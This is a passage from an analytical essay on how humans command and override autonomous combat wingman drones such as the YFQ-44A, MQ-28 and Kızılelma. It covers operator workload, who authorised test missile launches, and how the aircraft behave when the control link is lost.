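The third step probably matters most, because the lead can catch a misunderstanding if the wingman sends back its plan before acting on it. Otherwise, the lead has to infer the plan from the wingman's first few turns.

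Short delays add up. Suppose a position report is two seconds old when the pilot sees it, the pilot takes five seconds to read it and choose a correction, and the new order takes another second to arrive and take effect. A wingman flying at 250 metres per second will have covered two kilometres by then. This is trivial on a long patrol, but if the wingman is about to cross a border, the pilot has to notice the problem at least two kilometres early, and earlier still to leave room for the turn.

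If the flight autonomy is faulty, as it was in the YFQ-42A that crashed in April 2026, the pilot might see the symptoms in the wingman's reports but cannot correct them with any order.

### Operators on the ground

A YFQ-42A first operated under mission autonomy in February 2026, when General Atomics and Collins switched on what DefenseScoop calls an "autonomy mode". An operator on the ground sent commands to Sidekick, the mission autonomy software, for more than four hours. Ryan Bunge of Collins said the software supported a broad range of "combat-relevant behaviors" but didn't list them.

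The four-hour duration is good evidence that the connection between the two companies' software was robust. It is much weaker evidence of autonomy, because the number and type of commands are unknown. The description would fit an operator who sent a new heading every minute, 240 in all, and left the software almost nothing to decide, but it would also fit one who ordered a single long patrol and left the software to decide nearly everything.

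In April, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew a series of sorties with the YFQ-44A. The Air Force set up the unit in 2025 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how squadrons should use CCAs. The unit later took the aircraft to Creech, another Nevada base, for an exercise of several days that the Air Force announced in July. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that airmen there practised refuelling the jets, loading them with inert missiles and relaunching them. The jets also flew alongside crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the jets took orders from the pilots of those aircraft or from someone else.

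In these sorties, engineers handed the aircraft over to the people who will have to operate it. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, the unit's commander, said in MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* that he wanted to learn outside a traditional test environment. The Air Force's operational testers watched and collected data, and their commander said such exercises could inform fielding decisions much earlier than the normal process does.

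Ground crews may also affect overrides more than it seems. Before each launch, someone has to load the mission plan and its limits, presumably including any forbidden areas. An airman rushing to prepare a jet at a remote base could load the previous day's limits. The wingman would then follow those limits exactly, and the flight lead supervising it might have no way to see that they were wrong.

### Fighter pilots in command

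The Air Force chose the F-22 as its "threshold platform", the first fighter that must be able to direct CCAs. An official cited the F-22's availability and its role in the conflict the Pentagon plans around, according to Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit* (2025). The F-22's single seat makes override demanding, because the pilot has no second crew member to help.

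In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger over Nevada in a flight funded by the companies involved. L3Harris supplied the data links and a radio for each aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2025) said the pilot sent "control directions", which could mean anything from a heading to a whole patrol. The flight showed that the link and cockpit equipment worked, but it was weaker evidence about mission autonomy, because a drone following a command to turn makes few decisions of its own.

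The February 2026 flight added patrols and simulated engagements. ExecutiveGov reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to a single YFQ-44A, a real CCA instead of the stand-in used earlier.

That flight came closer to the intended arrangement than Have Raider II or Skunk Works' L-29 tests because one person flew a real fighter and commanded a production-type wingman at the same time. But the Air Force released no figures for the pilot's workload and didn't say whether the pilot ever changed an order, refused a proposal or sent the jet home. The flight therefore shows that a pilot can start a task from a single-seat cockpit, but not that the pilot can stop one that has gone wrong in the middle of a fight, which is harder.

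### Who authorised the missile launches

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A became the first American CCA to launch an air-to-air missile. Anduril's Mark Shushnar described the sequence in a statement quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, a running record of a target's position and movement. An operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired an AIM-120.

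The operator was on the ground, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis (2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*) that the missile was inert, so it presumably had a working motor but no warhead.

A human therefore decided to attack, and the Air Force promises that humans will continue to make this decision. CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", according to its *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. This rule for the CCA programme is stricter than the Pentagon's general policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09.

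The rule leaves some room for interpretation because a launch takes several steps. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes, said CCAs can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The operator approves the engagement, and the software handles the steps that follow.

An operator might approve a launch when the target is 60 kilometres away, and the software might wait for a better shot at 40 kilometres. If the two aircraft are closing at 500 metres per second, 40 seconds pass between the approval and the launch. In that time, a friendly aircraft could cross behind the target or a second contact could merge with the first, so the approval might apply to a situation the operator never saw.

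Designers can limit this by tying the approval to one track and one area, giving the operator a cancel command, or making the approval expire. A ten-second expiry keeps the human decision close in time to the launch, but an operator who misses the renewal loses the chance to fire. The Air Force hasn't published the parameters it used in July or said whether the operator could still cancel after giving the order.

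The target in the July test existed only as data. New Atlas reported that the aircraft sought out the target and locked on, but Shushnar said only that the software took in a track. A real radar can't detect such a target unless engineers feed it simulated returns. The test covered the steps from a human order to a missile leaving the aircraft, but not the judgement that most needs a human, which is whether a detected object is really an enemy.

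The YFQ-42A followed in November, firing an AIM-120 at another digital target over the Mojave Desert, Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The jet released the missile from an internal weapons bay, whereas the YFQ-44A carries its missiles under the wings.

General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) covers the benefits of the internal bay and the location of this launch, a Navy test range at China Lake in California, but does not identify who authorised the launch or describe the approval procedure. The Air Force's rule for the programme implies that a human operator gave the order. It is unclear whether that person was at a ground station, as New Atlas reports was the case in July, or in another aircraft.

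An operator at a test range has a steady link, expert advice and no other tasks, while a flight lead may be evading a missile. Unless the operator in the November test was in a cockpit, no announced American test has had a fighter pilot in command while the wingman fired a real missile.

### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

The F-22 pilot in October 2026 directed one CCA, but the Air Force plans for pilots to direct more. In March 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, arrived at the figure of 1,000 CCAs by assuming two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s. Lockheed Martin's *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* describes a touchscreen interface that can control multiple drones from an F-22 or F-35, but the interface may well let pilots command more drones than they can keep track of.

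In the earlier workload example, each wingman required one 15-second decision every two minutes, and a fighter pilot could supervise two wingmen. By the same measure, someone who only supervises could handle five.

Averages like these do not show the worst moments. The table's middle column gives the chance, if requests arrive at random, that another wingman requests a decision while the pilot is still answering the first. The last column assumes that one event, such as a missile launch, causes all the wingmen to request decisions at once.

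| Wingmen | Chance of a second request during a 15-second answer | Time until the last answer if all ask together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 15 seconds |
| 2 | 12% | 30 seconds |
| 4 | 31% | 60 seconds |
| 6 | 46% | 90 seconds |

Combat looks more like the last column, because wingmen in one formation tend to meet the same threats. At 250 metres per second, a fourth wingman that waits a minute for consent flies 15 kilometres in that time. Under management by exception with a 15-second limit, the pilot has time to review only one request, and the other three aircraft act on plans that no human has considered. With the same display, a pilot can therefore supervise four wingmen on patrol but perhaps only one or two under attack.

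A pilot can save time by commanding the aircraft as a group. The pilot tells four aircraft to withdraw south, and they divide the routes among themselves. This takes 15 seconds instead of 60, but a mistaken order affects all four aircraft, and a group command doesn't help when only one of them has a problem.

Adding a second crew member, as in Boeing's 2004 trial, is the more obvious remedy. That person can keep watching the wingmen during the lead's evasive turns, when a lone pilot would stop looking. By the figures above, this raises the number of wingmen from two to five in ordinary conditions.

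A second crew member helps less when requests arrive together, since one person still needs 75 seconds to handle five of them. The two crew members also need time to talk, because the one supervising the wingmen has to know what the pilot is about to do. The Air Force is starting with the F-22, a single-seat aircraft. To add a second crew member, it would have to assign the wingmen to two-seat fighters or build a second seat into a future fighter.

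A controller at a console in a larger aircraft further back avoids that problem. Such an aircraft can carry several controllers, who can answer several wingmen at once. They have bigger screens and a wider radar picture, and they do not have to evade missiles. However, the longer radio path gives an enemy more opportunity to jam the signal, and the controllers have a poorer sense of what the fighter pilots at the front can see and what they intend.

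Sharing the work also means the software needs a rule for choosing between two valid orders, such as when the controller sends a wingman north to search and the flight lead calls it back. Obeying the latest order to arrive is simple, but a delayed message could then cancel a newer decision. A safer rule gives each wingman one commander at a time, with an explicit handover. Perhaps either person could still order a recall or stop a weapon release, since an unnecessary recall wastes a sortie but a missed one could lead to the loss of a friendly aircraft.

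### Emerald Flag

The Air Force planned to use CCAs in a large formation for the first time in December 2026, at Emerald Flag, an exercise based at Eglin. Two aircraft of each type had flown from Nevada to Florida by early that month, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. The aircraft can't yet refuel in the air, so a lead who sends one on a long detour may leave it without enough fuel to return.

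The plan combines steps that were previously tested separately. According to La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026), CCAs and crewed F-16s, F-22s and F-35s are to find a threat, share its track, confirm that it is a valid target, choose an aircraft to attack it and complete the engagement with human authorisation. A pilot or another authorised operator can choose the attacking aircraft.

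That choice lets the human override the wingman even if it doesn't follow commands. A lead who doubts a CCA's decisions can give the shot to a crewed fighter and use the CCA only as a sensor. The lead loses some of the wingman's advantage but doesn't have to diagnose the fault first.

A large formation also creates errors that can't occur in a test with one wingman. Suppose an F-35 and a CCA both detect the same aircraft, but their reports place it three kilometres apart. The shared picture may then show two targets. The software might send a missile at each, and a lead pilot who sees two clear symbols has little reason to object. The pilot would be right to veto the second shot, but would know that only if they could see where each report came from.

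Pilots may be able to examine such cases afterwards with a tool described in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE*, which combines flight data with pre-mission information and lets pilots query the result. If the tool also records what the lead's display showed at each moment, instructors can tell whether the lead ignored a visible error or never had a chance to see it. They could then replay each override in a simulator without the human correction and count how many corrections helped.

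## Automated wingmen in other countries, 2021 to 2026

The US Air Force wants the pilot of a single-seat fighter to command its wingmen. Australia has so far given that job to an operator at a console in a much larger aircraft, who doesn't also have to fly a fighter. Turkey's manufacturer has published more about what its uncrewed fighter can hit than about who gives the order, and China has mostly displayed aircraft without explaining how people would control them. The commander's location affects what they can see and how quickly an order to stop can reach the wingman.

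### An operator in the back of an E-7A

Boeing designed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat in Australia for the Royal Australian Air Force, and it first flew in February 2021. On a typical mission, an operator on the ground oversees the take-off and then hands the jet to the crew of another aircraft, who assign its tasks. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Woomera* (2025), Pat Conroy, Australia's defence industry minister, contrasted this with an ordinary drone, which an operator pilots constantly. By then the jets had flown for more than 150 hours, and engineers had run over 20,000 hours of tests on a digital copy, so most of what the developers know about the aircraft's behaviour probably comes from simulation.

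The other aircraft has so far been the E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar, whose crew direct air battles from consoles in the cabin. Boeing (2025) reported that in June 2025, one operator aboard an E-7A controlled two MQ-28s in flight and a simulated third during a mission against an airborne target. Boeing had developed the underlying software with Australian government scientists and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test* (2025).

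An operator who only supervises could plausibly handle three aircraft. At the rate of requests in the earlier workload example, they would take up about 38% of the operator's time. But in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), Conroy announced a target of at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. Four fighters would then bring twelve wingmen, which would take up 150% of one operator's time. The E-7A would need at least three operators to keep each of them below 70%, or the fighter crews would have to handle some of the wingmen themselves.

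Putting the commander in an E-7A also concentrates the risk. If an enemy shoots down the E-7A or jams its links, every wingman under its control loses its commander at once, unless another crew can take over.

### Four commands and one missile

On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile over the Woomera range in South Australia. Boeing (2025) described the roles of the three aircraft in the test, which took off from separate places. An E-7A operator took "custodianship" of the MQ-28 once it was airborne, meaning responsibility for safety and the engagement. An F/A-18F Super Hornet, a two-seat fighter, flew in formation with the MQ-28, then identified and tracked the target. All three aircraft shared the targeting data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

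The whole engagement took four human commands, according to FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*. The right-hand column of the table gives the inferred effect of a refusal at each point, assuming the software waits for every command.

| Command | What the MQ-28 did next | If the human had withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Take off | Took off and climbed | The jet stays on the ground |
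| Fly a combat air patrol | Patrolled until it had a target | The jet needs another task or a recall |
| Commit to the intercept | Moved into position for a shot | The jet stays on patrol, and the operator can still send it later |
| Arm and fire | Launched the missile and sent it updates on the target | The jet keeps its missile but is now much closer to the target |

The order to take off presumably came from the ground, since the E-7A operator had not yet taken charge. The last two commands are a clear case of management by consent, because the operator decided whether to attack and the software determined how to fly the intercept.

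Stopping the attack after the last command would have been much harder than withholding that command. A missile averaging 1,000 metres per second takes 32 seconds to reach a target that is 40 kilometres away and approaching at 250 metres per second. The MQ-28 was sending updates to the missile while the missile flew, so cutting them off might have made it miss, but it is unclear whether the operator could do that. The trade outlet Defense-Aerospace (2025) points out that Boeing and the government did not release the full control scheme or the details of the data links.

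The test also split two jobs that a lone fighter pilot does together. The Super Hornet crew identified the target, while the operator who could refuse the shot was in the E-7A. If the Super Hornet crew had realised at the last moment that the target was friendly, they would have had to tell the E-7A operator, who would then have had to stop the MQ-28. If that took eight seconds, an MQ-28 and a target closing at 500 metres per second would have come four kilometres nearer to each other. But both crews were looking at the same target data, so each had a chance to catch the other's mistake.

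The MQ-28's target was a real aircraft, whereas the American CCAs that fired missiles in 2026 aimed at digital targets. The Australian test is therefore better evidence that a chain of human approvals can work with a real track. It is weaker evidence about the wingman's ability to assess a target by itself, because neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the MQ-28 could have identified and tracked the target without help, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. Everyone also knew what the target was, so the operator had no reason to refuse, and the test didn't show whether a refusal would have stopped the shot.

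### Valiant Shield 2026

In June 2026, an MQ-28 joined Valiant Shield, a large American-led exercise in the Pacific. Americans ran the MQ-28 team and Australian airmen observed, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drone Debuts In Large-Force Combat Exercise In The Pacific* (2026). In *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (2026), Pacific Air Forces said the jet would fly offensive and defensive missions against enemy aircraft alongside crewed fighters, with a human "in the loop for all critical decisions", but didn't list those decisions.

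Kadidal (2026), in *Ghost Bat conducts MUM-T flight with F-15EX*, reported that the MQ-28 flew with an F-15EX, a two-seat fighter, over the Philippine Sea. But Trevithick (2026), in *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots*, found it unclear whether the F-15EX or any other crewed aircraft directly commanded the MQ-28.

The people controlling the MQ-28 may all have been on the ground. Tran (2026), in *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*, describes a ground control unit on the small island of Rota, where the main aim was to learn how to deploy and sustain such aircraft from a bare airfield. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel White, whose airmen supported the operation, said the control unit needed electrical power, which required fuel. Jamming is the obvious threat to an override, but a control unit at a remote base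 could also lose power for lack of fuel, leaving its operator unable to recall the jet.

General Kevin Schneider, who commands Pacific Air Forces, said after the exercise that the two countries could start to look at command arrangements and authorities. They would have to settle, for example, whether an American pilot who commands an Australian jet can authorise it to fire, and whether an Australian operator can still stop it from firing. Schneider's remark suggests that they had not yet settled these questions in July 2026.

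### Kızılelma

Turkey's Kızılelma is a jet-powered uncrewed fighter made by Baykar. On 29 November 2025, nine days before the Australian shot, it used its own radar to detect a jet-powered target drone off the Black Sea coast and destroyed the drone with a Gökdoğan missile from beyond visual range. Baykar's press release on the test appears in Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing* (2025). Janes also reported that the Kızılelma's own radar detected the target.

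Ten days earlier, Baykar had rehearsed the shot with two Turkish F-16s. One flew in close formation with the Kızılelma, and the other served as the target. The Kızılelma locked on to the target at 30 miles and fired a simulated missile. Baykar's *Historic Trial for Bayraktar KIZILELMA* (2025) presents the successful test of a data link as one of the most important parts of the flight. That link sent the target's position and speed from the aircraft to its missile. An override would need a different link, from a human to the aircraft, and Baykar didn't describe how that link performed.

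During the live shot, the head of the Turkish air force and the general in charge of its combat forces rode in F-16s nearby. Baykar wrote that they were "overseeing the historic strike from the cockpits", which may mean that they commanded it or only that they watched. In its press release, the company didn't say who controlled the Kızılelma or who cleared it to fire. Crews at ground stations operate Baykar's earlier drones, so a ground crew seems most likely here too.

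Baykar also claimed, incorrectly, that no other uncrewed aircraft had ever fired at a target in the air. An American Predator fired a missile at an Iraqi fighter in 2002. A crew on the ground was flying that Predator by remote control, so a missile launch from an uncrewed aircraft doesn't show that software chose to attack, or even chose the manoeuvres.

Two Kızılelma prototypes flew in close formation a month later, on 27 December 2025, which is better evidence of software at work. *KIZILELMA, milli süpersonik füze JET230 ile 120 km’den denizdeki hedefi vurdu* (Aslıyüce, 2026) attributes the flying to Baykar's fleet software and an "autonomous combat pilot". Holding formation requires constant small corrections, but the goal is simply to stay at a set distance and angle from the other aircraft. The software didn't have to judge an enemy's intentions or choose a tactic.

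Close formation complicates override. If an operator recalls one of the two aircraft, its software must turn it away from the other, and the other aircraft's software must not follow it. Baykar's claim covers only the formation flying, so it is unclear whether the company tested recalling one aircraft from formation.

The questions about control now apply to an aircraft in production, the Kızılelma. In July 2026, a production model hit a target at sea with a supersonic missile from more than 120 kilometres away, according to *Türkiye's Bayraktar KIZILELMA hits target in 1st live-fire test with JET-230 missile* (Kabakcı, 2026). Baykar's chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, led the test, which could mean anything from supervising engineers to giving the order to fire.

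The Turkish tests provide more evidence than the Australian one about whether an uncrewed jet can find a target, and much less about whether a human can stop it. A jet with its own radar doesn't need a Super Hornet to track the target, but its designers can still make it wait for a human before it fires.

### Chinese aircraft on display and in flight

The FH-97A is the Chinese design that most resembles an American CCA, judging by its announced capabilities. A state-owned company unveiled it at the Zhuhai air show in 2022 as a companion for the J-20 stealth fighter. It is supposed to fly ahead of the J-20, warn of threats, jam radars, absorb attacks meant for the pilot and carry up to eight small missiles. The company showed a mock-up at Zhuhai again in 2024, but as of 2026 no public image proved that an FH-97A had flown.

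A prototype of the GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing drone, flew in 2013. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released a film of a GJ-11 flying with a J-20 and a two-seat jamming aircraft, the J-16D. Like the photographs from Valiant Shield, the film doesn't show how the drone was controlled. The GJ-11 could have been following orders from one of the crewed jets, orders from the ground or a route loaded before take-off.

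China has also built a two-seat J-20, and many observers expect the person in the back to direct drones. This would make sense for the same reasons that a second crew member would help an American flight lead. But that person could also handle jamming or manage the wider battle, and a second seat doesn't show which of a wingman's actions would need consent.

None of this shows how a Chinese pilot would override a wingman, or whether one ever has. Foreign officials haven't publicly explained it either. When a reporter asked about the wingman-style drones in Beijing's September 2025 parade, Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, head of Australia's air force, said the countries concerned had not offered him briefings on them. Conroy said he was confident that the MQ-28 was world-leading but would not discuss what intelligence he had seen, so it is hard to give his comparison much weight.

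### Airbus's Wingman and its replacements

In Europe, Saab flew a Gripen E in 2025 with the Centaur software choosing the manoeuvres and a pilot aboard. European projects for uncrewed wingmen have demonstrated less in flight. Airbus displayed a full-scale model of its Wingman in Berlin in June 2024. Airbus' *Unmanned escort for manned fighter jets* (2024) presents it as support for Germany's crewed fighters until a new generation of combat aircraft arrives in 2040. Airbus promised that pilots in the command aircraft, initially the Eurofighter, would always make the final decisions.

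That promise would mean a heavy workload for some of those pilots. TWZ's *Stealthy Fighter-Like Wingman Drone Concept Unveiled By Airbus* questions whether the pilot of the planned electronic-warfare Eurofighter, a single-seat jet, could control wingmen on top of the jet's other missions. The Tornado ECR, which it is due to replace, has a second crew member. More autonomy would reduce the pilot's workload by leaving more decisions to software, so workload may shape the division of control as much as any stated principle does.

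In November 2026, Airbus paused development of the Wingman because the aircraft could not be ready by the earlier date that Germany now wanted. The company did not rule out returning to the design, but turned to a different one, the U760 Ravenstorm. The Ravenstorm was also a full-scale mock-up when Airbus displayed it in June 2026, as Jennings (2026) reported in *ILA 2026*.

Airbus also offers the U740 Valkyrie, an American aircraft that Kratos already produces, with an Airbus mission system called MARS. According to Airbus (2026), the combination is supposed to work alone, in a team of drones or with crewed aircraft. Airbus was preparing two Valkyries for a first flight with MARS in March 2026. The Valkyrie's earlier flights are good evidence that the airframe works, but they can't show how a German pilot's order would pass through MARS, or whether the pilot could interrupt an action that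 MARS had begun.

Boeing is competing for the same German order with its MQ-28. It partnered with the German arms company Rheinmetall in March 2026 and says the aircraft could be operational in Germany by 2029, according to Aeronautics Magazine's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Take Center Stage as Europe Rearms Wingman Drone Fleets* (2026). An E-7A operator was in command in the MQ-28's published tests, so if Germany bought the aircraft, it would have to show separately that a Eurofighter pilot could do the same job.

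The fighter that was meant to command Europe's later wingmen is also in doubt. *First Take, June 15, 2026* (Warwick, 2026) reported that France and Germany have abandoned their plan to develop a next-generation fighter together. German pilots may therefore command wingmen for longer than planned from cockpits that were not designed for that purpose.

### Competition and human control

Many people expect competition to erode human control because they think a state will let its software act alone if it believes a rival already does. In August 2026, a journalist asked Admiral Mark Hammond, the chief of Australia's defence force, whether Australia would inevitably follow enemies who took humans out of the loop. His answer, in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, ADSTAR Summit* (2026), was about strategic thinking and the value of allies, and he didn't say whether Australia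 would follow.

The flights and displays described here can't settle the matter either. To measure a change, researchers would need to compare similar missions by the same country in different years. They would also need to know which actions required consent, how long the human had to veto an action, and what the aircraft did if nobody answered. Australia's four commands are the closest to such a measurement, but they come from a single shot, with no earlier one for comparison. Even if a later shot took three commands, Boeing might only have combined the first two.

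Pressure has affected schedules more visibly. Wing Commander Phillip Parsons said the Australian team went from idea to missile shot in nine months, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), and Airbus set its Wingman aside to meet Germany's date. Hurried engineers may well spend less time testing what happens when a human overrules the aircraft. That would weaken human control without any government deciding to give it up, but neither programme has published enough about its testing to show whether this happened.

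Secrecy could also matter because planners who can't see how much a rival leaves to software may assume the worst. A mock-up like the FH-97A could then influence other countries' designs even if it never flies. Accidents sometimes reveal information that governments withhold, as when Russia lost an S-70 combat drone over Ukraine in 2024. Countries have put the commander in different places, but no public measurement so far shows that competition has changed how much any of them leaves to software.

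## Lost links, bad data and faulty software

Whether the commander of an uncrewed jet is in a fighter, a converted airliner or a control station on a small island, orders travel by radio and software aboard the jet must carry them out. An enemy can jam the radio or feed the software false positions, and the software itself can be faulty. How the jet responds depends largely on choices that engineers and mission planners made before take-off.

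### From silence to a preset

An industry committee that advised the FAA, the US aviation regulator, adopted definitions that divide the loss of a control link into stages. The committee dealt with civil drones, but designers of a military wingman face the same choices.

The first stage is an interruption, in which the link is missing, broken up, too slow or unreliable. The aircraft carries on with its task for up to the "decision time", the longest wait permitted. If the link hasn't recovered by then, the aircraft enters the lost-link state and begins its preset manoeuvres. A link counts as interrupted if a human couldn't use it to step in safely and in time, so one that delivers every message 20 seconds late may qualify.

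The software usually detects a lost link when expected messages stop arriving. If the lead's aircraft sends a short signal every second, several missed signals in a row start a timer. Under radio silence there are no such signals, so the two aircraft would need prearranged check-in times.

The FAA's glossary divides the link into an uplink, which carries commands, and a downlink, which carries the aircraft's status. If only the uplink fails, a flight lead can see the wingman flying to the wrong place but can't stop it. If only the downlink fails, the lead can order a recall but won't know whether it worked. The wingman won't detect a failed downlink unless the lead's aircraft acknowledges its reports.

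It is hard to choose the decision time, which is how long an aircraft waits before responding to a lost link. DroneUp says the autopilot on a small delivery drone it operates waits five seconds after losing contact with the drone's communications computer, then flies back to its launch point. A jet at 250 metres per second covers 1.25 kilometres in five seconds and 15 kilometres in a minute. If the wait is short, a wingman may abandon its task whenever it banks and its own wing blocks the antenna, but a longer wait means it flies further with nobody able to stop it.

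The committee's report includes a proposed rule requiring every preset to specify a route, an altitude, a speed, a holding point and how long to wait there before landing. FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, an instruction for air traffic controllers, adds places to end the flight if the aircraft can't be recovered. A military planner has roughly five presets to choose from, and each is wrong in some situations.

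| Preset | Works well when | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The interference is brief | The jamming continues, and the jet circles in one place until an enemy finds it or fuel runs low |
| Return to base | The jet's own radio has failed | The lead still needs it, or friendly air defences mistake it for an enemy |
| Continue the task | The task needs little supervision | The lead has just learned that the task was a mistake |
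| Land elsewhere | Fuel is low or the jet has damage | The runway is blocked or within the enemy's reach |
| End the flight | The jet is out of control and heading for people | The link was about to recover, or the wreck falls where the enemy can collect it |

Planners can combine preset responses to a lost link, for instance by having a wingman hold for five minutes and then return. But an enemy who learns that wingmen go home when the link fails can remove them from the battle by jamming it, without firing. If the wingmen are set to continue instead, jamming can stop the lead from recalling them.

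A preset can also go out of date, for example if the route home crosses a missile site that nobody knew about at take-off. The rule proposed to the FAA would have the pilot update the preset during the flight, which is reasonable for a cargo drone but demanding for a pilot in a dogfight. The simulated Automated Wingman of 1995 had no preset for when it was separated from its lead. It chose its own course of action, so the lead couldn't know in advance what it would do.

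If the link fails, radar can help a lead who knows the wingman's preset lost-link procedure judge whether anything besides the radio is at fault. If the wingman was supposed to turn for home after 60 seconds and does so, the radio is probably the only problem. If it flies somewhere else, something more is wrong. This judgment is harder in a mixed formation. According to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, manufacturers and operators use different lost-link procedures, which makes it harder for air traffic controllers to predict what a drone will do.

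### An order to fire when the link fails

Suppose the lead approves an attack, the link fails ten seconds later, and the wingman won't be in a good firing position for another 30 seconds. The designers must decide whether the approval still stands. If it lapses when the link fails, a jammer can stop every wingman in range from firing, but if it stands, the wingman may fire while the lead is trying to cancel the attack.

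Whether approvals should stand or lapse depends on how often leads change their minds and how much worse a wrong shot is than a lost one. Suppose a lead would cancel one approval in 200 during those 30 seconds, and a wrong shot does 300 times as much harm as a lost one. Letting 200 approvals stand then does as much harm as losing 300 shots, while letting them lapse loses 199. Lapsing is better on these invented numbers, but letting approvals stand would be better if leads cancelled only one in 400.

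The US Air Force's promise that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" doesn't settle this, because a human did approve the shot.

After launch, the wingman may still be sending the missile updates on the target, as the MQ-28 did in Australia. Programming the wingman to stop these updates whenever it loses contact with the lead aircraft isn't obviously safer, because a missile with old information may search with its own radar near the target's last predicted position and find a different aircraft. Continuing to guide the missile towards the approved target is probably less risky, unless the lead aircraft's crew has realised that the target is friendly.

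### CODE, 2018 and 2019

DARPA built Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) for drones that lose contact with their operators. Before CODE, according to DARPA (2019), a drone that lost contact reverted to its last programmed mission. CODE's software let a group of drones share their findings, reassign tasks and keep pursuing the commander's objectives. For example, if a missile destroyed one of six aircraft searching an area, the other five could take over its part of the search.

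In 2018 the team tested the software for three weeks in Arizona with up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones. At first, a human commander set the objectives and supervised. The testers then degraded or cut communications and denied the drones satellite navigation for extended periods. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the drones found and engaged both planned and unexpected targets behind simulated air defences. In February 2019, six real Tigershark drones and up to 14 simulated ones flew four more runs.

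The drones still exchanged small amounts of data with each other, and C4ISRNET (2019) reports that they served as one another's radio relays and navigation aids. If an enemy had also blocked those shorter links, the drones would have had to operate separately.

The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. DARPA scaled the simulated threats to match, but radio and computing delays stay the same however fast the aircraft fly. If a group takes ten seconds to agree on a new plan, drones at 25 metres per second move 250 metres in that time, while jets at 250 metres per second move 2.5 kilometres.

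CODE is good evidence that a team of drones can keep doing useful work without a commander. But DARPA published neither a success rate nor a comparison with runs in which the human stayed connected, so it's unclear how much the commander's absence hurt performance. The drones also engaged unexpected targets without live human direction, which the Air Force's rule for CCAs would forbid with real weapons.

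Newer wingmen have flown faster and done more, but apparently with working links. In December 2025, the Navy's two BQM-177A jets flew a mission beyond their remote operator's visual range, a first according to Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. When an F-22 flew with an MQ-20 in February 2026, the drone used its own sensors to make decisions, according to General Atomics' president in AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026). Neither account mentions anyone deliberately cutting the link, nor does ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, which covers the October flight. The Have Raider team did test a loss of communications in 2017, but with a safety pilot aboard. CODE therefore still seems to be the fullest public test of uncrewed aircraft that had to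 operate on their own.

### Navigation without satellites

Without satellites, an aircraft can estimate its position from its own motion. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up the measurements to get speed and then position. Jamming can't affect the sensors, but small errors accumulate in the position estimate.

A drift of one nautical mile (1,852 metres) an hour gives an error of about 600 metres after 20 minutes (1,852 × 20/60). That is the same as misjudging the aircraft's speed by about half a metre per second.

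Whether a 600-metre error matters depends on the task. It would hardly affect a wingman searching the sea along tracks five kilometres apart. Over mountains, the same error would make automatic ground collision avoidance useless or dangerous. A runway is often only about 45 metres wide, so a wingman following a preset to return and land needs another way to find it. The FAA's committee recommended research on vision systems that could land a drone automatically during a long, widespread satellite outage.

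Aircraft can limit the drift by comparing radar or camera images with a map, or by sighting stars. A group can also measure the distances between its members. If six aircraft have independent position errors of about 600 metres, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error to 600/√6, or about 250 metres. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the same false signal has caused in all six.

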